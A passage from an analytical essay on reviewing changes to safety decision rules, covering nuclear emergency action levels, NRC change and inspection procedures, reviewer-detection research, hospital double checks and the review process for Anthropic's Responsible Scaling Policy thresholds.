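The evidence for the increase is also weaker than the headline suggests. The researchers' preregistered comparison used only the first set of data and gave an increase of 1.0 point, which could easily have been chance (p = 0.6). The 1.4-point figure comes from adding the second set, an analysis they chose after running the experiment, and is on the edge of statistical significance. The applicants were also checking their own code, so the study is more direct evidence about initiators than about reviewers.

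The low detection rate may be the more important finding for anyone who relies on review. The applicants were trained, were competing for a job, and had the explanation of the 99s in front of them. More skilled applicants noticed the error more often overall, but there was no sign that an expected result misled them less.

Ferman and Finamor suggest that researchers would check more thoroughly if they had to publish their code or have it reviewed, but they tested neither measure. A reviewer of a rule change can work out the right result first, so that a wrong one is surprising. The vent monitor's threshold of 200 stands out to a reviewer who has just calculated 100, but looks normal to someone with no figure in mind.

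### Seniority and deadlines

A reviewer may notice a possible error and say nothing, or may never look closely because the author is senior or the change is urgent. The evidence for this comes mostly from interviews. Cymek cites studies of health workers who double-check medicines. These studies found a risk that staff would defer to authority, skip the check under time pressure and feel less responsible for the result.

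Bertović ran the closest experiment on seniority. Telling people that the first inspector was highly experienced did not make them less careful, but that inspector was a stranger with no power over them. A junior engineer who questions a department head's draft risks an awkward conversation and perhaps a bad appraisal, and the experiment did not include such risks.

Cymek's image searches are weak evidence that deadlines make reviewers miss more. The frame around each set of four images turned yellow after 24 seconds and pink after 36. Cymek asked people to avoid the pink frame, but they could search for as long as they liked without penalty. In the first experiment, people stayed within the limit on average and sped up as the session went on. All three groups found fewer than half of the targets on average. Cymek thinks they would have found more with less time pressure, but every group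 had the coloured frames, so the experiment can't show how much difference the frames made.

None of these studies tested a remedy for deference or haste. Individual feedback might help a little by giving reviewers a personal reason to be thorough, but it could do harm if managers also judged reviewers on speed. Feedback on missed errors would not help a reviewer who saw the error but was afraid to raise it.

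Reviewers also need to know that somebody will act on what they report. Vogtle's staff failed to act when the vendor found the transposed thresholds. A plant could refuse to approve a change until the initiator has answered every objection in writing. A junior reviewer would then only have to write an objection down, and a senior author who wanted to dismiss it would have to give a reason.

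## What the reviewer compares the change against

The errors a reviewer can catch depend on what they have to compare the change against. A careful, independent reviewer who is willing to object can still approve a wrong rule because nothing in the document contradicts it. Vogtle's transposed thresholds, for example, looked wrong only when compared with the engineering calculation, and in the case of the earlier 60-fold error, the calculation was wrong too.

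*The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (Farrag, 2026) measured this effect, though with AI models as the reviewers. An AI model planted nine errors in each of 47 public software design documents. Each document came with a scripted conversation in which a developer had agreed the design. Some reviewers received only the document, while others also received the conversation. In one conversation, the developer had asked for pending chat commands to expire after 60 seconds, but the document gave five minutes. Someone reading only the document could understand it perfectly and see no problem.

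| Planted error | Found with the document alone | Found with the conversation too |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed decision is missing | 62.4% | 94.8% |
| The text conflicts with a requirement stated only in the conversation | 0.2% | 98.3% |
| The error is visible in the document itself | 88.4% | 87.5% |

The 0.2% figure is low partly because Farrag discarded any conflict that trial reviewers could spot without the conversation. The missing decisions were not filtered this way, so they are better evidence. The model read each document three times. With the document alone, it found 79 of the 141 missing decisions every time, 19 once or twice and 43 never, so another reading would probably have added little.

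These percentages don't apply to human reviewers, because models from one family prepared the errors and did most of the reviewing, and AI models also judged the results. But a human reviewer who had never seen the 60-second agreement couldn't have known about it either.

### Four references

The reviewer of a decision rule can compare the draft with four references, each of which exposes different errors.

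| Reference | Errors it can expose | Errors it can't expose |
|---|---|---|
| Previous version | Deleted words, changed symbols, moved numbers | Errors the old text already contained |
| Bases document and its sources | Conditions that don't fit their purpose, miscopied thresholds | Errors in the sources themselves |
| The plant and its instruments | Thresholds off the scale, wrong units, missing displays | A wrong number that the monitor can display |
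| Behaviour of the rule when run | Cases that get a different class, or none | Errors that both versions share |

Comparing the draft with the previous version takes no knowledge of reactors, and software can do it, but the reviewer has to choose the right previous version. Cooper's wrong symbol was in both Revision 69 and Revision 70, so comparing those two would have shown no difference, and only a comparison with the originally approved wording would have exposed the error.

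A form from the McGuire nuclear plant, *Emergency Plan Change Screening and Effectiveness Evaluations 10 CFR 50.54(Q)*, shows how easily a reviewer can miss a change of meaning among routine ones. It lists 58 changes to the plant's emergency action level (EAL) bases for a July 2019 revision, with the old and new wording side by side. In 25 of them, the initiator removed the title "EOF Director", because the director of the emergency operations facility no longer classified emergencies.

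One of those 25 changes also altered the emergency class. The initiating condition for HU7.1 had described conditions that warrant "an Alert", and the revision changed this to "a UE" (Unusual Event). The stated reason covers only the job title. A reviewer who had just approved several identical deletions could easily have missed the change of class.

The new wording is almost certainly right. Nebraska Public Power District explains that in Cooper's scheme, the second letter of an EAL's identifier gives its class, and U stands for Unusual Event. McGuire's identifiers follow the same pattern, and its bases for HU7.1 describe an Unusual Event. So the old wording was wrong, unless someone miscopied it onto the form. The reviewer can find the difference by comparing the versions, but needs the bases document to decide which one is correct.

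At Cooper, the bases entry for each EAL contains its initiating condition, exact wording, applicable operating modes, rationale and source references. A reviewer can therefore check separately whether the wording matches, whether it serves its purpose and whether the sources support it.

The bases document is a weaker reference when the initiator edits it as part of the same change. After experience at the Catawba plant, the initiator at McGuire added a sentence to the bases about leaks that operators can't isolate within 15 minutes. A reviewer who checked a rule against that sentence would be comparing one part of the initiator's work with another. The earlier bases or the source documents would be a better reference.

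Even an accurately marked-up draft leaves out the consequences of the change. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that software reviewers can easily spot an obvious error inside the marked lines, but that traditional tools don't show them what the change affects elsewhere. Ginna's wrong containment threshold was a problem of this kind, because one entry in a table changed the final classification.

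Showing reviewers the effects of a change may help. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment by Hanam and colleagues in which 11 practitioners and students found more bugs in less time when they used a tool that traced the impact of each code change. Eleven people are too few to show how large the benefit is. The reviewer of a decision rule can get similar information by running the rule.

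### Running both versions of the barrier rule

Suppose again that someone accidentally deletes "or potential loss" from Cooper's three-barrier rule. The condition for a General Emergency then becomes "loss of any two barriers and loss of the third barrier".

The sentence is still grammatical, and the classes still run from less to more serious. The only clue to the error is that the sentence is now a roundabout way of describing the loss of all three barriers. An editor trying to help might shorten the wording to say that directly, which would remove the clue and make the error look deliberate.

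The reviewer runs the rule by listing every combination of barrier states and writing down the class each version gives. The table shows all 27 combinations. Where the classes differ, the original rule's class comes before the arrow and the altered rule's class comes after it.

| Fuel cladding | Reactor coolant system | Containment intact | Containment potentially lost | Containment lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
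| Intact | Intact | No class | No class | No class |
| Intact | Potentially lost | Alert | Site Area | Site Area |
| Intact | Lost | Alert | Site Area | Site Area |
| Potentially lost | Intact | Alert | Site Area | Site Area |
| Potentially lost | Potentially lost | Site Area | Site Area | Site Area |
| Potentially lost | Lost | Site Area | Site Area | General → Site Area |
| Lost | Intact | Alert | Site Area | Site Area |
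| Lost | Potentially lost | Site Area | Site Area | General → Site Area |
| Lost | Lost | Site Area | General → Site Area | General |

The deletion reduces the number of General Emergencies from 4 to 1 and raises the number of Site Area Emergencies from 16 to 19. The reviewer should compare the two versions for each combination, because two mistakes in opposite directions could leave the totals unchanged.

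The reviewer can check the change against the initiator's description without knowing the right class for each combination. If the initiator has described the change as layout only, no combination should change class, and any difference means that the draft or the description is wrong. If the initiator meant to change the rule, they can list in advance which combinations should change class. The reviewer then checks that those combinations changed and no others did.

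The method depends on applying the words literally. Someone who knows the rule well may fill in the table from memory and so give the altered version the original rule's answers. It would be safer to have a different person work through each version, or to have someone who doesn't know the rule do both.

### Looking for gaps and contradictions

The reviewer can find some errors by running a single version, without comparing it against anything. A rule can give no answer for a case, or two conflicting answers. For example, if one line of a rule covers readings above 100 and the next covers readings below 100, the rule gives no answer for a reading of exactly 100.

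Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory built software to find faults in requirements written as tables. *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications*, by Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw, describes the technique. Two of the main tests check that a table covers every case and that no two of its entries conflict. The technique also detects circular definitions.

Manual review alone can miss many flaws in requirements. *Tools for constructing requirements specifications* (Heitmeyer, Archer and colleagues, 2005) describes a test on the requirements for the flight software of the A-7, a military aircraft. Two independent teams had already inspected them by hand. Within a few minutes, a checking tool found 17 missing cases and 57 places where more than one result was allowed, even though the requirements were set out in tables designed to make such flaws obvious.

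In a later test on a commercial flight guidance system, software tools found 28 errors, many of them serious, in requirements that the project leader described as the team's best effort to get them right by hand. Heitmeyer and colleagues were promoting their own tools and don't say how many errors the human teams had already removed. But two separate teams had missed these errors, which the software found by going through the cases systematically.

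This kind of test would not have caught the missing "or potential loss". The three affected combinations still meet the condition for a Site Area Emergency, so the altered rule gives them the wrong class but leaves no gap. It has no contradiction either, because the crew always declares the highest class whose condition is met.

### Verification and validation

Nuclear plants also verify and validate revised rules. Broadly, verification means checking whether the text is correct and agrees with its sources, and validation means checking whether people can use it with the equipment they have.

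*Emergency Plan Change Screening and Effectiveness Evaluations 10 CFR 50.54(Q)* lists questions for each. For validation, the reviewer confirms that the control room has the necessary readouts, that the labels and units match, that every value is within the instrument's display range, and that the display is fine enough to tell one value from the next. The question about range would expose the faults found at Kewaunee, Prairie Island and Crystal River 3 if the reviewer checked the actual instruments.

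During verification, the reviewer checks whether the wording is unambiguous, the sources are current and appropriate, and the radiation monitor settings allow for background radiation. The reviewer also checks that each alarm sounds at or below the EAL threshold, so that the crew gets a warning no later than when it must declare an emergency. None of these checks requires anyone to work through the possible cases and see whether the class has changed.

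One person may do both jobs at McGuire, but that person must know the subject, must not be the author and must come from another discipline. Specialists in engineering, radiation protection or risk assessment must also review some changes.

The plant's emergency preparedness manager chooses the validation method:

- In a walkdown, somebody takes the draft to the equipment and finds each instrument it mentions. This is the best way to catch a threshold that the display can't show, but it reveals little about the rule's logic.
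- In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an imagined accident and classify it using the draft. If two of them read the same sentence differently, the wording needs work.
- In a simulator trial, a crew uses the draft in a replica control room while an accident unfolds. This can expose a rule that is clear on paper but too slow to apply within 15 minutes.

The form also allows validation through training or another method that the manager specifies. For the 58 changes, the manager specified "Read and Review", so nobody had to take the draft to the control room or try it on a scenario. That seems reasonable for spelling corrections and a deleted job title. The manager also waived the specialist reviews on the grounds that no initiating conditions were changing, but the change from Alert to Unusual Event was in an initiating condition.

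Tabletop exercises and simulator trials test only the cases that arise in the scenario. If the three barriers fail one step at a time, each going from intact to potentially lost to lost, an accident that ends with all three lost passes through seven of the 27 combinations of barrier states. Just before the end, two barriers are lost and the third is potentially lost, which is always one of the three cases that the deletion affects.

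Such a scenario could therefore expose the missing words, but only if the examiner had worked out the right class without using the altered rule. A scenario that stopped earlier, or in which the last barrier went straight from intact to lost, would not expose them. Working through all 27 combinations on paper takes less effort than running a scenario, but it doesn't show whether a crew under pressure could apply the rule.

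### What inspection research adds

Software engineers have studied formal review since 1976, when Fagan described a process for inspecting code at IBM. Code, like a decision rule, can read well and still do the wrong thing.

Review comments often concern style or maintainability rather than faults in the logic. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper arguing for replacing human inspection with AI, cites research in which most review comments were style corrections, minor improvements and questions about intent. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, cite an older finding that 75% of the defects found in code review made the code harder to maintain without affecting how it worked. A long list of corrections is therefore poor evidence that the reviewer has checked what the rule does.

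Researchers have tried to improve fault detection by telling reviewers how to read. In ad hoc reading, reviewers use their own approach. In checklist reading, they look for listed faults. In perspective-based reading, each reviewer reads as someone who will use the document. *An Efficient Approach for Reviewing Security-Related Aspects in Agile Requirements Specifications* (2020) gives the example of a tester, who works out what test cases the requirements would need.

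The experiments give conflicting results on which method is best. *On the Impact of the Model-based Representation of Inconsistencies to Manual Reviews* (2017) lists several in which perspective-based reading did better, including one with professional developers. It lists an experiment by Sabaliauskaite and colleagues as having comparable findings. But *The Role of Cognitive Abilities in Requirements Inspection* (Broccia, Vegas and Ferrari, 2026) reports that students in that experiment found 69% of defects with perspective-based reading and 70% with a checklist.

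*An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009) found no significant difference between checklist-based and ad hoc code reading in defects detected, effort or false alarms, and cites two earlier experiments with similar results. A checklist probably helps most when its items require the reviewer to consult another reference. For example, a reviewer has to look up the monitor's range to answer whether a threshold is within it, but can tick "unambiguous" without checking anything new.

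For decision rules, the tester's perspective looks the most promising, because a reviewer who works out test cases is likely to run the rule on them. None of these experiments used emergency procedures, so this is a judgement about how well the perspective suits the task.

The size of a change also matters. Rahman and colleagues analysed 330,343 proposed multi-file code changes from 182 projects. Each additional file reduced the odds that a given file would receive any comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, ten more files would cut the odds by about 60%. Review tools normally list files alphabetically. Of the files listed first, 56.7% later needed a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those listed thirtieth.

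That difference is small, and a later bug fix may be unrelated to the change under review. Smaller changes weren't always safer, since the risk was lowest at around ten files. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment that gives better evidence on the effect of a file's position. The 106 people who reviewed code in it were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file than in the last.

A plant could put changed decision points at the front of the review package and issue layout changes separately from changes in meaning. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* warns that unrelated edits make reviewers more likely to miss the important ones. Reviewers could easily have missed McGuire's change from Alert to Unusual Event in this way.

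Reviewers also differ greatly from one another. Nolan, Pickard and colleagues (2015), in *When two is good company, but more is not a crowd*, report individual detection rates of between 30% and 94% of defects for six reviewers of software at Rolls-Royce Corporation, which makes aircraft engines. As authors, the same six people introduced between 0.5 and 18 defects per 1,000 lines, and good authors were not necessarily good reviewers.

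These figures suggest that the pairing of author and reviewer matters a great deal. If the most error-prone author works with the best reviewer, about 1.1 defects per 1,000 lines will escape review. With a reviewer who detects 45% of defects, the number rises to 9.9. Nolan and colleagues recommend never pairing an error-prone author with a reviewer who finds few defects.

The range from 30% to 94% comes from conference slides that don't give the number of defects behind each percentage, so chance could account for some of the spread. The slides also don't show whether the six people reviewed equally difficult work or had the same reference documents. The rates count only defects that somebody eventually found, so the true rates are probably lower. A second study at the company found a tenfold difference between reviewers, which makes it less likely that the variation is due only to chance.

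In another set of the company's figures, requirements reviews caught 458 of the 882 defects they should have caught (52%), and design reviews caught 77 of 276 (28%). The reviews had not become more effective despite detailed checklists.

Reviewers may vary partly because their memory and expertise differ. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes an experiment in which reviewers with greater working memory were better at finding defects spread across several places. The wrong threshold at Ginna also had effects in several places. Writing out the 27 combinations would leave reviewers with less to remember.

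The reviewer's expertise may matter more. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites research that found more defects after release in parts of a program where a larger share of the reviewers lacked expertise in that part. For a plant, this supports having someone who works with a monitor review changes to its threshold.

Adding a diagram to written requirements doesn't reliably help reviewers find faults. Broccia and colleagues asked 38 master's students to inspect requirements with and without diagrams. Students who scored highly on both working memory and mental rotation were worse at detecting faults when they had the diagrams, but better at explaining the faults they did detect. A plant that turns a written rule into a flowchart should test whether its reviewers find more errors with the flowchart.

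### What a comparison cannot settle

Running two versions of a rule on every case will find every difference in their behaviour, but it can't show which version is right. It will flag the correction of an old error as a difference and miss any error that both versions share. To decide between them, the reviewer has to check them against the bases document, its sources or the plant. If the documents are wrong too, as Vogtle's calculation was, somebody has to derive the answer again.

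Some rules are meant to cover events that nobody predicted, so they have no complete list of cases. McGuire's HU7.1, for example, applies when other conditions, in the Emergency Coordinator's judgement, warrant an Unusual Event. A reviewer can still check that the wording matches the definition of the class, which would have revealed the mistaken "Alert".

Judgement also affects the inputs to the barrier rule. McGuire's scheme lets the Emergency Coordinator decide that a barrier is lost or potentially lost even if no instrument has reached a threshold. The 27-case table tests how the rule combines those decisions, but it doesn't test whether the coordinator makes them well.

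A tabletop exercise can help test whether the wording is clear. If several qualified coordinators separately classify the same written scenario and reach different answers, the wording may be too vague to guide them. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the wording is clear, since they may all have misread it in the same way.

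## Deciding which changes get a full review

Every change process starts with a screening, in which somebody decides which changes need a full review. Plants need this step because many changes only correct spelling or page numbers. The person who initiated the change often does the screening. The screening can go wrong, and a full review can't catch errors in a change that never reaches it.

Initiators are badly placed to screen out accidental errors. They describe the change they meant to make, so their description leaves out any accidental difference between that and what they typed.

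Screening mistakes are also hard to notice when a dangerous change gets a light review, because probably nobody will look closely enough to find the danger. A reviewer who gives a trivial change a full review soon sees that the full review was unnecessary.

Suppose a plant's drafts contain 100 errors, and a full review catches 90% of the errors it covers while a light review catches 20%. If screening sends drafts containing 30 of the errors to light review, 31 errors will escape, 7 through full review and 24 through light review. Even if full review caught every error it covered, those 24 would escape.

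### The US rule for emergency plans

US nuclear plants change their emergency plans under a federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.54(q), which is a condition of their licences. The NRC's *Guidance on Making Changes to Emergency Plans for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2015), a draft revision of the agency's guide to the rule, divides the work into a screening and an evaluation, both done by the plant's own staff.

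| Stage | Question for the plant's staff | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Do other change processes also apply? | If so, staff must follow those too |
| Screening | Is this a change to the emergency plan? | If not, 50.54(q) does not apply |
| Screening | Would the plan still meet the federal standards? | If not, the plant must request an exemption |
| Screening | Does the change involve anything that supports an emergency planning function, such as classification? | If not, the plant can go ahead |
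| Evaluation | Would the change reduce the plant's ability to perform that function? | If so, the plant needs the NRC's approval first |

Staff screen a change to decide whether someone has to evaluate it. The evaluation, not the screening, determines whether the change weakens the plan. Staff should normally screen each change separately, but they may group changes that are identical, that depend on each other or that follow from another change. They may also group editorial changes, such as formatting, spelling or punctuation, if these do not change the intent.

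Staff first find out why the existing text is the way it is, then compare the proposed plan with the version the NRC last approved. They must answer yes or no to whether the change makes the plan less effective, so a plant can't call a reduction "minor" and go ahead without approval. The NRC gives the example of a plant that wants to replace its full-time fire department with shift workers who have other duties, backed by a fire department further away. Firefighting would start later, so the plant needs approval.

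An earlier draft, the NRC's *Clarifying the Process for Making Emergency Plan Changes* (2009), predates the present version of the rule but applies the idea to individual emergency action levels, with more specific tests. A change reduces effectiveness if it could cause an event to be classified too low or too high, or if it moves a threshold without a matching change in the regulatory basis. A plant that installs a new radiation monitor may still change the threshold reading without approval, as long as the new reading represents the same dose.

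Under these tests, a plant would need approval to delete "or potential loss" from the three-barrier rule. But staff apply the tests during the evaluation, which they skip for a change they have screened as editorial.

If the evaluation shows a reduction, the plant applies to amend its licence. It sends the NRC every affected page, the reason for the change and its grounds for believing the plan still meets the standards. The NRC can approve, deny or return the application. If there is no reduction, the plant makes the change, reports it to the NRC within 30 days with a summary of the analysis, and keeps the record for three years. The NRC wants staff to write out their reasons because a ticked box doesn't show what the reviewer considered.

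### Inspection after the change

NRC inspectors look at these changes later. The NRC inspection procedure *Emergency Action Level and Emergency Plan Changes* (2026), which took effect on 1 July 2026, allots 10 to 12 hours for this work at each plant every two years.

Inspectors must review every change to the EALs and their bases document that the plant has not already sent to the NRC for approval. This includes changes that staff label "editorial", such as a changed symbol in an EAL. For the rest of the plan, inspectors choose a sample from a list that needs to give only the title and scope of each change, so they could easily leave out a change with a misleading title.

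An inspector who spent all the allotted time on McGuire's 58-change revision would have 10 to 12 minutes per change, but that time also has to cover the plant's change procedures and its records of related problems. If a revision is too big to review in the allotted time, the inspector can consult headquarters about sending it there for review.

Under the previous procedure (NRC, 2016), inspectors checked every change in their sample for reductions in the plan's effectiveness. They now do this only for changes to the four planning standards that matter most to risk, which cover classification, notification, accident assessment and protective action. For other changes, they check only that the plan still complies with the regulations.

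Inspectors also check that screeners know which version of the plan to compare against and have written more than "yes" or "no". If the plant has broken the rule since the last inspection, inspectors consider whether an accurate screening could have prevented the violation.

All this happens after the change, so a faulty rule could be in force for almost two years before an inspector sees it. The NRC also warns that an inspection without findings does not amount to approval.

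The rules may soon change, as the NRC announced a proposal on 1 July 2026 to broadly revise its reactor regulations. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (NRC, 2026) includes emergency preparedness among the areas to revise, and one aim is to remove prescriptive wording "of lesser safety significance". Its summary of those changes does not mention 50.54(q).

### How changes avoid a full review

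Callaway's forms for a change to one of its emergency procedures, *Emergency Implementing Actions* (2024), include a separate route for an "administrative correction". It requires only one signature, from the department head or a designated approver. The section for the preparer, the technical reviewer and validation does not apply. The approver may well be someone other than the person who wrote the change, but nothing on the form requires them to compare the old and new text.

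In the same section, staff record whether a change affects the emergency plan and therefore needs a 50.54(q) screening. As the form is worded, staff could skip this step too for an administrative correction, though another Callaway procedure may still require the screening.

The 2024 change did get a screening. Staff had added instructions for setting the alarm on a meter, including "Alarm set at 5 and locking ring locked". The preparer connected the change with the standard on radiation exposure but decided that it needed no evaluation, because it only gave guidance on operating equipment. This explanation is proper, but it doesn't mention the alarm setting of 5. The preparer was right if the procedure already specified that setting, but otherwise the change also set an alarm level. A reviewer would have to read the rest of the procedure to find out whether it did.

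At Cooper, Nebraska Public Power District classed the correction of its altered symbol as editorial and so did no full evaluation. That decision was reasonable, because NRC guidance compares a change with the approved plan, and the correction restored the wording that the NRC had approved. The correction did change the rule that had been in force the day before, since a reading exactly at the threshold no longer called for an Unusual Event.

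The reformatting that introduced the wrong symbol is more worrying, but the utility did not report how staff had screened it. If they screened it as a layout change, they gave it nearly the same label as the later change that corrected the symbol.

The NRC observed in 2009 that comparing a proposed change with the approved plan or with the current one should give the same answer if the plant has handled every earlier change correctly. At Cooper the answers differed because an earlier error had gone undetected. A plant could routinely check for such errors by comparing the rules in force with the approved version whenever it opens the document for another change.

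Staff at Cooper Nuclear Station also labeled a larger change as editorial. In 2020, *Emergency Plan Implementing Procedure 5.7.1, Revision 66* moved the plant's own statements in the bases document ahead of the generic industry ones. The station reported that no statements were deleted or revised, but the purpose was to put the most important ones first, so staff presumably expected the order to affect readers. According to the procedure, the NRC expects plants to evaluate changes to the bases under 50.54(q) because the Emergency Director consults them during an event. Staff can also lose a line by accident when they rearrange a long document.

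At McGuire, the preparer set aside 32 of the 58 changes as editorial, one of them only in part. The change from "an Alert" to "a UE" (Unusual Event) went on to evaluation, but in a group described only as removing the EOF Director from classification. In 2009, the NRC gave this kind of change as an example of one that could put an event in too low a class. Even if it was a correction, the change needed a separate entry with its own reason.

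Change 57 in *Emergency Plan Change Screening and Effectiveness Evaluations 10 CFR 50.54(Q)* is even harder to check because it covers spacing, capitalisation and indentation "throughout" the document without giving the locations or the old and new wording.

Both plants' screening forms have spaces for a reviewer's and an approver's signatures, so the preparer's answer is not final. But the reviewer reads the preparer's description and conclusion first, so this is a primed check.

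### Telling a harmless change from a harmful one

A formatting change is harmless if everyone would still apply the rule the same way in every case it covers. One of McGuire's changes clearly meets this test. The word "Site" was on the line above "Area Emergency", and the initiator moved it down.

Other formatting changes are less safe because they can alter a rule's meaning. Indentation can show which conditions an "or" joins. Capitals can also matter. McGuire's document prints words such as UNPLANNED and IMMINENT in capitals, apparently to mark specially defined terms. A comparison symbol is a decision point and should never count as formatting.

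The usual definition of an editorial change does not help much, because it requires the intent to stay the same. To judge that, someone has to understand both the old and new rules, which is most of the work the editorial label is supposed to save.

A plant could rely less on the initiator's label by having software compare the draft with the approved text. Differences in spacing and table layout could go to a light review, except where the layout affects the logic. Any change to a number, unit, comparison symbol, time limit or emergency class, or to an "and", "or" or "not", would automatically go to full review. At McGuire, 18 of the 32 editorial changes affected only spacing, line breaks or table layout. A person would have had to look at the other 14, but most would have taken seconds.

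Software could also check the description of a change by applying the stated change to the old text and comparing the result with the draft. For McGuire's HU7.1, it would delete "EOF Director" from the old sentence. The result would still differ from the draft, where "exist" had become "existing" and "an Alert" had become "a UE". The reviewer would then see the change of class separately from the identical deletions.

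Neither comparison would show whether a difference matters. For that, the reviewer still has to run both versions of the rule.

### How many changes should get a second check

Safety specialists disagree about how widely to require second checks, and the dispute is clearest in hospitals. Some hospitals require a second check for every drug or every intravenous drug, while others require it for only a few drugs.

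The main argument for checking every high-risk drug or change is that nobody then has to predict where the errors will be. A broad requirement is also easier to enforce, since staff can't avoid a check by calling a task routine. And a few minutes of a colleague's time matters little compared with a death or a missed emergency.

ISMP, by contrast, prefers a few well-placed checks. It does not recommend independent double checks for all high-risk tasks, all children or even all "high-alert" drugs, the ones most likely to cause serious harm when staff make a mistake. Its main reason is that staff with too many checks to do rush them, and the checks become a superficial routine. ISMP also wants hospitals to first consider stronger measures, such as barcode scanning and computer alerts that block an unsafe order.

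Koyama and colleagues doubted that double checks prevent much harm, because few drug errors injure anyone. ISMP replied that the drugs it would select for double checks are much more dangerous than average. This is a good argument for being selective, but there is little direct evidence that selective checking works better. Of the 13 studies in Koyama's review, only two tested double checks limited to the most dangerous drugs.

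ISMP calls the cost of double-checking "considerable" but gives no figure. As a rough indication, double-checking took 17 hours of nursing time per 1,000 doses in the Australian geriatric trial.

The better policy depends on how much reviewers' attention suffers when they check everything, and on how accurate the screening is. In the example of 100 errors, selective review catches 69, so a plant that reviewed everything more hastily would do better only if it caught more than 69. If the screening sent only 10 of the errors to light review, selective review would catch 83, and the plant reviewing everything would need to catch more than 83.

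For emergency classification rules, the best policy is probably to give every change to a decision point a full review, however the change is labeled, and to be selective about the rest. Changes to decision points are rare enough for a plant to review them all in full.

A plant could measure the accuracy of its screening by sending a random sample of the screened-out changes to full review. This would take time, because even if 60 such reviews found no errors, the true error rate among screened-out changes could still be as high as about 5%. The plant could also use decoy drafts to measure how much reviewers' accuracy falls as their workload rises.

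ISMP wants hospital trials that measure errors reaching patients and the harm they cause, without relying on staff to report their own mistakes. Researchers would also record whether each check was independent and complete. To settle the dispute, they could give similar wards equal staff time for checking and randomly assign some to check every high-risk drug and others to check only a few. None of the studies that ISMP describes made this comparison.

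## How AI developers review changes to their own safety rules

AI developers write decision rules too, and some change them often. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has issued nine versions of its main safety policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Policies like this contain capability thresholds, which determine what precautions a developer takes once its models can do something dangerous. A chatbot's system prompt, the instructions it receives before every conversation, is also a set of decision rules. So is the configuration of a safety test, which controls, for example, whether the model can reach the internet.

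### A threshold with three readings

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a threshold for AI systems that automate AI research. A model crosses it if either of two conditions holds, the first being that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five.

The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, so that the trend would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

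The wording matters because once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must get an outside review of its next risk assessment if the public version leaves out important information. If Anthropic also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay development until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

The threshold was less clear in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February. The test was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". According to Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026), readers noticed after the release that this phrase could mean either that AI progress had doubled in speed or only that researchers had become twice as productive. Version 3.1 adopted the first meaning 37 days after Version 3.0 took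 effect.

In version 3.4, in July, Anthropic also decided that steady or slowing AI progress should not count as meeting the threshold, even if it is much faster than it would be without AI tools, because AI might only be making up for a slowdown from other causes. The company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

A reviewer could have checked for these ambiguities by applying the rule to invented cases. Anthropic's example of ordinary progress is a ninefold yearly increase in a combined measure of computing power and efficiency. Two years of that progress in one year would be an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). The table covers cases where AI can't yet replace the researchers and where any acceleration comes from automation and would continue.

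| Invented case | Researchers at least twice as productive | Progress twice as fast as without AI | Threshold in version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity doubles, and progress rises from 9-fold to 20-fold a year | Yes | No | Not crossed |
| Productivity triples, and progress stays at 9-fold but would have fallen to 3-fold without AI | Yes | Yes | Not crossed |
| Productivity rises tenfold, and progress rises from 9-fold to 81-fold a year | Yes | Yes | Crossed |

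The first case would be classified differently under the two meanings that readers found in version 3.0. If two people had classified it using the February draft and disagreed, Anthropic could have fixed the wording before publication. In the second case, progress is twice the rate expected without AI, but no faster than the best rate in the past. The model does not cross the threshold because version 3.4 says "both", but it would if somebody changed that word to "either".

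### Who may change the policy

Under Anthropic's current procedure, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes. This officer is in charge of carrying out the policy. The board approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with the power to elect directors. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog.

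The procedure has initiators and an approver but no technical reviewer. Anthropic may well have people who check drafts closely, but the policy does not require this or describe what they would check.

Anthropic documents a fuller review for its Risk Reports than for changes to the thresholds those reports apply. It publishes these assessments of its models every three to six months. Staff experts draft each report, then others in the company look for weak methods and gaps in the analysis. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive this feedback with the draft. The trust can also demand an outside review.

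The trust also has less power over changes to the policy than over some decisions made under it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that the board and the trust must both approve a decision to go ahead with a model if that decision relies on a comparison with the risks other developers already impose. Anthropic has to consult the trust about a change to the policy but does not need its consent.

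The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy, approves decisions made under it and receives reports that somebody has broken it. Anthropic limits this concentration of duties somewhat by letting staff report to an executive who does not answer to the officer, and by requiring that any report about the officer's conduct go to a board member. These arrangements help if someone breaks the policy, but do little to expose a badly drafted change that everyone then follows.

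About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside organisation to check whether it has kept its main procedural commitments. The review does not cover "substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm that the board approved a new threshold without considering whether the threshold made sense.

By May 2026, Anthropic had posted marked-up copies that let outsiders see what had changed in versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not in 3.0, the version with the most changes. The changelog explains 11 changes for version 2.0, but for version 3.0 it has only one sentence and a link to a post about the company's reasons. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite might be unreadable, so a table listing every old commitment, with its replacement or the reason for dropping it, would be more useful.

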